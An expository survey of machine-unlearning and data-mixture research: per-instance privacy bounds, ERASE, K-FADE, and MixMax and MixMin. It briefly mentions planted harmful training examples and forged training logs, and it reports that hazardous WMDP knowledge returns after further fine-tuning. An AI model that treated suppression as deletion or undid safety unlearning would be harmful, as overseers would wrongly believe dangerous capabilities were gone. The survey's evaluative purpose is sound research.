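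The paper describes a simple way to use the figures for unlearning. After each deletion request, the owner checks whether the current model's distribution is still close enough to what retraining would give, counting earlier deletions too. The owner keeps the model if it is and retrains it otherwise. The paper proves that this works even if people choose their requests in response to earlier results. The method saves no computation at present, because the check takes several training runs.

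They also suggest a replacement for forged training logs. If an example has a strong privacy guarantee, the same sequence of saved weights would have been almost as likely without that example. A model owner accused of using the example could submit the original weights with a dataset that leaves it out. An auditor with only this evidence couldn't tell whether the accusation was true.

### Predicting the cost of unlearning

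A simple way to make a model unlearn examples is to keep training it on only the remaining data. In *Leveraging Per-Instance Privacy for Machine Unlearning*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Thudi and colleagues (2025) predicted how long this takes from each example's "privacy loss", which is how much information about it leaks over a whole training run.

Their theory covers noisy gradient descent, in which both the original training and the unlearning add noise at every step. Earlier work by Chien and colleagues had shown that the extra training brings the model closer to a retrained one exponentially fast. The starting distance therefore matters, and the privacy loss from *Gradients Look Alike* limits it. If P is an example's privacy loss and τ is the permitted distance from a retrained model, it is enough to train for

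k ≥ A · ln((B·P + C·r) / (τ − r′))

steps. A, B and C are constants (C is not the clipping length here), and r and r′ measure how far the original training was from converging. The required number of steps grows only with the logarithm of P, so doubling an example's privacy loss adds at most A · ln 2 steps. But τ has to be larger than r′, because the unlearned model has had k more steps of training than the retrained one and the method doesn't correct for this.

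The proof does not need a convex loss, but it assumes that gradients are limited in size and change smoothly. The result gives a sufficient number of steps, though some examples with a high privacy loss might need far fewer. It doesn't give values for the constants, so an owner can't use it to decide when to stop. It also applies to only one example at a time. In tests, the group bounds from *Gradients Look Alike* were too loose to separate groups that clearly took different amounts of time to unlearn.

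For the experiments, they instead averaged the individual privacy losses in each group. They estimated these from 35 checkpoints of a single training run, which takes much less compute than the repeated runs in the earlier paper but gives a rougher estimate. They made five forget sets of 1,000 examples each, ranging from low to high privacy loss, and counted how many passes through the remaining data it took to get within 5% of a retrained model. They compared the models by accuracy on the forget set and by membership inference, among other tests.

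On both CIFAR-10 and SVHN, forget sets with a higher average privacy loss took longer to unlearn. This was also true for ordinary SGD, which the theory doesn't cover. Ordinary SGD adds no noise, and without noise the formula for privacy loss doesn't give a finite value, so the authors calculated the loss as if training had included a small amount. The ranking of examples stayed about the same whatever amount they assumed, but the values themselves don't guarantee anything.

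They also matched up the neurons of the unlearned and retrained models and measured how much the loss rises along a straight line between the two sets of weights. This rise, or barrier, was initially higher for forget sets with a high privacy loss. After unlearning, it was about as high as the barrier between two separately retrained models. This is a stricter test than accuracy alone, though two models can pass it and still differ in ways that an attacker could use.

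Simpler measures, such as the length of an example's gradient halfway through training, correlated strongly with privacy loss and would be enough for a rough ranking. But privacy loss was better for finding the examples that are hardest to unlearn. In groups of 600, 1,000 and 2,000, the examples with the highest privacy loss took longer to unlearn than those selected using any of the three other measures compared. This makes privacy loss useful for testing new unlearning methods, which may look better than they are if researchers try them only on easy examples.

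### Fitting the noise to the deleted example

Benarroch, Atif and Cappé (2026), in *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds*, used the differences between examples to decide how much noise to add when unlearning. They cite both papers as evidence that examples differ, but say that nobody had yet used such figures to build an unlearning method with a formal guarantee.

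In their method, the owner also continues training on the remaining data, adding noise in proportion to a weighted sum of the deleted example's gradient lengths during the original training. For training without noise on a smooth convex loss, the owner can calculate this sum exactly by storing only one number per example. With noisy training, the gradients are random, and the authors have a proof only for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Clipping can't provide the limits they need because it gives every example the same maximum.

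They tested this by training a linear model to estimate distances in photographs of rooms, using features from an existing image network. The median example needed one-eleventh of the noise that would cover every example. At ε = 0.1, the typical error after unlearning was between 0.8 and 3.0 metres for most of the five examples they looked at closely, compared with 4.5 metres when they used the maximum noise for every example.

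The amount of noise reveals something about the deleted example, and Benarroch and colleagues separately calculate the privacy loss from disclosing it. They also say that, as far as they know, the random minibatches in Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues' setting prevent anyone from deriving a numerical guarantee for each example. For deep networks, the main obstacle is bounding how a single example's gradients behave over a whole training run.

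## Experiments with unlearning and data-mixing methods

### Putting task data in the prompt

In *Unlearnable Algorithms for In-context Learning*, Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues (2024) kept the network's weights free of data that people might want deleted, so they did not have to trace an example's influence through training. Their method covers task data, the examples a company uses to adapt an existing language model to a particular job. Fine-tuning, the usual way to do this, continues training the model on those examples. In-context learning instead puts a few worked examples into the prompt before each question and leaves the weights unchanged.

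Researchers often regard exact unlearning as the "gold standard" for safety, according to *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025), but after fine-tuning it requires at least some retraining. SISA, an earlier method from Papernot's group, reduces the amount of retraining by splitting the data into, for example, four parts, training a separate model on each and combining their answers. Deleting an example then requires retraining only one of the four models, but every query has to go through all of them.

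To exactly unlearn an example used in a prompt, the owner has to choose the other examples as if the deleted one had never existed. This is easy if the owner picks examples at random, but on some tasks a more careful choice gives better answers. Auto Chain-of-Thought, for instance, groups similar examples into clusters and uses the one nearest the centre of each cluster, so that the prompt covers a variety of cases. Every example affects the centres slightly, so each deletion requires clustering the whole dataset again.

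Muresanu and colleagues' method, ERASE, uses a clustering algorithm by Ginart and colleagues that rounds each cluster's centre to a point on a grid. Removing one example from a large dataset moves a centre only slightly, so it usually rounds to the same point and the clusters stay the same. For a dataset of n examples, the probability that a rounded centre changes is proportional to 1/n, and clustering again takes time proportional to n. These cancel out, so the expected time for a deletion doesn't grow with the dataset. It doesn't depend on the size of the language model either. A coarser grid makes deletions faster on average but the clusters less accurate.

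Thudi and his coauthors tested ERASE with the language model LLaMA on 15 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection designed to be difficult for such models. ERASE beat Auto Chain-of-Thought on three of the four tasks where they compared the two. With three or four examples in the prompt, ERASE was as accurate as fine-tuning on several tasks but less accurate on others, and they could not explain the difference.

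The table shows the computation required for one task, Sports Understanding, in floating-point operations. The last column is the number of queries per deletion request at which each method requires as much computation as fine-tuning a single model.

| Method | Cost per deletion | Cost per query | Break-even point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, one model | 71 trillion | 7.0 billion | – |
| SISA, four models | 14 trillion | 27.9 billion | 2,700 queries |
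| Two examples in the prompt | almost 0 | 20.7 billion | 5,200 queries |
| Three examples | almost 0 | 27.6 billion | 3,400 queries |
| Four examples | almost 0 | 34.5 billion | 2,600 queries |

With two examples, each deletion saves 71 trillion operations but each query costs 13.7 billion more, which gives the figure of about 5,200. On Timedial, a dialogue task with much longer inputs, the limit is only about 440. (The paper's table says 40, but its own cost figures imply 440.)

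A popular service might answer millions of queries for every deletion request, in which case retraining would take less computation overall. Owners can also collect several requests and retrain once for all of them. But the fine-tuning datasets in these tests were fairly small, and a larger one would increase the computation needed for retraining without making the prompt longer. Muresanu and colleagues reported that all the faster unlearning methods they studied increased the computation needed per query, and they left open whether this is unavoidable.

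The final version, *Fast Exact Unlearning for In-Context Learning Data for LLMs* (Muresanu, Thudi and colleagues, 2025), again reports accuracy similar to fine-tuning and deletion that takes much less computation. As the 2024 version points out, outsiders still can't verify exact unlearning, for the reasons given in Thudi's earlier work, and someone with access to the model before and after a deletion may be able to work out what the deleted example was.

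### Suppressing a model's outputs

In-context learning doesn't help with data from a model's original training, because those data remain in the weights. McKinney and colleagues developed K-FADE, an approximate method for unlearning such data. It is meant for a developer whose model produces unacceptable outputs, perhaps because it memorised private details or because someone planted harmful examples in its training data. The developer collects samples of these outputs as a forget set and chooses a retain set on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. Many earlier methods combine gradient steps that raise the loss on the forget set with others that preserve behaviour on the retain set, but they need careful tuning and estimate their effect on the retain set from small samples.

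K-FADE builds the protection into the step itself. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the forget set, which is the direction in which that loss rises fastest. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the model's outputs on the retain set change by about ½ δᵀGδ on average. This change is a KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximate measure of curvature that describes how sensitive the outputs are to changes in the weights. For a fixed change in these outputs, the loss on the forget set rises most in the direction G⁻¹g. The full update is

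θ_new = θ + α · (G + λI)⁻¹g / √(gᵀ(G + λI)⁻¹g)

where θ stands for the weights, α sets the step size and the small term λI keeps the calculation stable.

Suppose a model has only two weights, which affect the forget set equally, so g = (1, 1). The outputs on the retain set are 100 times as sensitive to the first weight, so G has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Then G⁻¹g = (0.01, 1), so the update changes the first weight only 1% as much as the second. For the same change in outputs on the retain set, this update raises the loss on the forget set about five times as much as changing both weights equally would.

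In a real model, G has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too large to store. K-FADE therefore uses an approximation called K-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and describes each with two small matrices, one for its inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion numbers with two million. An earlier method, SOUL, kept only the diagonal of a curvature matrix and so ignored interactions between weights. When McKinney and colleagues tried a diagonal version of their method, it disturbed the retain set much more for the same amount of unlearning.

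Their first test used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. They applied eight K-FADE steps to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model with seven billion weights, and compared the results with those of two earlier methods, RMU and ELM. MMLU tests general knowledge, and in MT-Bench GPT-4 scores the model's answers out of 10. The last row gives the average KL divergence from the original model on 30,000 ordinary instructions.

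| Test | Original model | K-FADE | RMU | ELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology (lower is better) | 64.3% | 30.1% | 30.4% | 29.8% |
| WMDP cybersecurity (lower is better) | 44.7% | 27.7% | 27.1% | 27.3% |
| MMLU | 58.4% | 57.2% | 57.5% | 56.7% |
| MT-Bench | 7.2 | 6.91 | 6.71 | 6.86 |
| Change in ordinary outputs | 0 | 0.029 | 0.053 | 0.067 |

All three methods brought the model's accuracy close to the 25% it would get by guessing. K-FADE's main advantage was that it changed ordinary outputs only about half as much as the others did. The K-FADE paper introduced this measure, which is close to what K-FADE is designed to minimise, though G was not calculated from these instructions.

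Some serious side effects do not show up in the averages. K-FADE and RMU made the model produce gibberish on a small share of prompts. For K-FADE, these prompts were mostly about cell biology, virology and genetics, so a student with a harmless question could get a useless answer. ELM had fewer such cases but damaged the model's ability to program.

### Imitating a retrained model

The second benchmark, ToFU, tests whether unlearning gives the same outputs as retraining. Researchers fine-tune a model on questions and answers about invented authors, then try to make it unlearn some of them. "Forget quality" is the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned model with one never trained on those authors. The test uses the probability each model gives to correct answers relative to similar wrong ones. A value near 1 means the test found no difference. "Model utility" combines scores on the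 remaining authors, real authors and general facts.

When the forget set was 10% of the authors, a single K-FADE step on Llama-2-7B gave a forget quality of 0.85, compared with 0.02 for SimNPO, a strong recent method. Utility was 0.57 for K-FADE, 0.52 for SimNPO and 0.61 for the retrained model. With 5% of the authors, forget quality was 0.87 for K-FADE and 0.63 for SimNPO. The comparison may favor K-FADE, because it was tested with a range of step sizes while SimNPO was run with its default settings.

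K-FADE was also much worse than retraining at preserving what the model knew about the other authors. With the 10% forget set, its answers about them scored 0.52 on a measure of how closely they matched the correct wording, compared with 0.98 for the retrained model. Its answers about forgotten authors could be obviously broken. When asked which genre one of these authors wrote in, the retrained model invented a plausible answer, horror, while the K-FADE model repeated variations of the author's name.

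On a smaller model, computing the most accurate version of the curvature matrix took about as long as repeating the fine-tuning without the forget set. Faster versions worked nearly as well, and a developer can save the matrix for later requests. But if the unwanted data came from a short fine-tuning run, repeating that run without it may be better. K-FADE is more useful for data from a model's original training, where retraining takes much more computation.

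### Suppression is not deletion

None of the methods withstood further training. After 200 steps of fine-tuning on harmless biology papers, nearly all of the model's WMDP biology performance returned. Even training on Wikipedia articles undid RMU and ELM, while K-FADE was more resistant. The developer can partly restore the unlearning by saving the difference between the weights before and after it and adding that difference to the fine-tuned model. This worked better for K-FADE than for the other two methods, even after fine-tuning on the forget set itself. The technique is useful for a company that lets customers fine-tune a model on its servers, but not once the weights are public.

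Judging K-FADE by the model's outputs, as McKinney and colleagues do, doesn't really conflict with Thudi's earlier argument that unlearning is a property of the training procedure when the goal is suppression. A developer who wants a model to stop producing certain outputs can test for them, whatever data the model learned from, and has no reason to fake the result. McKinney and colleagues say they are not addressing people who withdraw their data, and that some uses need formal guarantees, which K-FADE doesn't provide.

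The ToFU experiments are harder to reconcile with the earlier argument. Their formal goal is to approximate the weights of a retrained model, a type of definition that Thudi rejected in the earlier paper, and privacy is one of the stated reasons for it. A good ToFU score shows only that two models behave alike on one set of questions, so a person's data could still influence the model. The fine-tuning results suggest that K-FADE leaves much of the knowledge in place, because 200 steps on harmless papers are unlikely to have retaught it. The difference in purpose therefore resolves that conflict for developers who want to suppress outputs, but K-FADE is still not a way to honour a deletion request.

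### Choosing training data for the worst-off group

Thudi's two papers with Maddison are about choosing data before training. In *MixMax*, Thudi and Maddison (2024) looked for the proportions of data that minimise a model's loss on the group where it performs worst, a goal called group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). Earlier methods have guarantees only when the loss is a convex function of the model's weights, which it isn't for neural networks. In practice, giving each group equal weight sometimes works better than those methods.

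Thudi and Maddison analyzed the model's predictions instead of its weights. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, is convex in the predicted probabilities, even for a neural network. They prove that if the model can represent any bounded function and the loss is bounded, the best model for the hardest mixture of the groups also has the lowest worst-group loss. The hardest mixture is the one for which the lowest achievable loss is highest.

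For cross-entropy, the best model's loss on a mixture is the average entropy of the labels given the inputs, which measures how unpredictable the labels are. This entropy is a concave function of the mixture proportions, so the search for the hardest mixture can't get stuck at a local maximum that is lower than the global one. The same is true for squared error, with variance in place of entropy.

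For example, suppose there are no inputs, and the label is "yes" for 90% of group A and 20% of group B. If A's share of the data is λ, the fraction of "yes" labels is 0.2 + 0.7λ. Entropy is highest when this fraction is 0.5, so λ should be 3/7. A model trained on that mixture predicts "yes" with 50% probability and has a loss of 0.69 on both groups. With equal shares, it would predict "yes" with 55% probability, and its loss would be 0.62 on A and 0.76 on B.

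The fairer model here is useless because it always predicts 50%. In one of the paper's own illustrations, two groups had exactly opposite patterns, and the best solution was again random guessing.

To find the proportions in practice, MixMax trains one model on each group and uses the models' predictions to estimate the loss for any mixture. The developer can then train a new model on the best mixture or combine the existing ones. If the groups have different inputs (covariate shift), MixMax also needs to estimate how common each input is in each group, which can take a lot of data when the inputs are complex.

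In tests on artificial sequences, MixMax found better proportions than equal weighting and an earlier method called DoReMi, especially when the groups were very different. Thudi and Maddison also tried it with XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees, for which the only existing option was to balance the groups. They tested 12 combinations of groups and input features, using US income data and labels describing photographs of celebrities. MixMax matched or beat balancing on worst-group accuracy in all 12. The three gains they highlight, of 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points, all came from tests in which they had removed most of the features. They warn that developers could use group DRO to claim that a model is fair when it still has social biases.

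### Choosing training data for a particular task

*MixMin* is for a developer who wants the model to do well on one target task. The direct approach is to train a model on each candidate mixture and test it, but the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of sources. Thudi and colleagues found a shortcut that works if the loss is cross-entropy or squared error, there is no covariate shift between the sources, and the model is flexible enough to be optimal for every mixture. Under these conditions, the best model for a mixture is the weighted average of the best models for each source:

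f_λ = λ₁f₁ + λ₂f₂ + …

The developer therefore needs to train only one model per source, then find the proportions that minimise the loss of the averaged predictions on the target task. Finding these proportions is a convex problem. If 40% of the target's labels are "yes" and the sources are groups A and B from the example above, A's share should be 2/7, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.4.

Real models are never quite optimal, but the paper proves that if their predictions are within ε of the best possible, the chosen proportions increase the loss by at most 2Cε, where C measures how sensitive the loss is to changes in the predictions. The condition on covariate shift holds for language models trained to generate text from scratch, because they have no separate inputs, but it excludes most image classification.

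Thudi and his co-authors tested MixMin on SlimPajama, a collection of text from seven sources. Their targets were three sets of questions about science and everyday physics, and a collection of mathematical web pages. They used models with 160 million weights to find how much text to take from each source, then trained a model with 410 million weights on the resulting mixtures. The search took 0.15% as much computation as the final training run and reduced the loss on the targets by 1–5%. Accuracy on the questions improved in most cases. Random search did worse even with 100 times as much computation.

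They also used MixMin to predict the results of laboratory tests on molecules, with data from up to about 1,280 other tests. With only the first ten tests in the collection, MixMin did about as well as using all the data in their natural proportions. With more tests, it improved average precision, a score between 0 and 1, by 0.03 to 0.15. All ten target tests measured whether a molecule is toxic to cells, and so did most of the sources to which MixMin gave the most weight. It also gave a high weight to one test with no apparent connection to its target.

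MixMin works better than its theory can explain. In the chemistry experiments, averaging the small models' predictions gave much worse results than training a new model on the same proportions. If the small models had been close to optimal, as the theory assumes, the two methods would have performed about equally. Cutting the computation for the small language models to a hundredth made little difference to the quality of the proportions. Thudi and his coauthors don't know why such poor models are good enough. They suggest that the best proportions may not depend on model size, but they tested this only up to 410 million weights, which is small for a modern language model.
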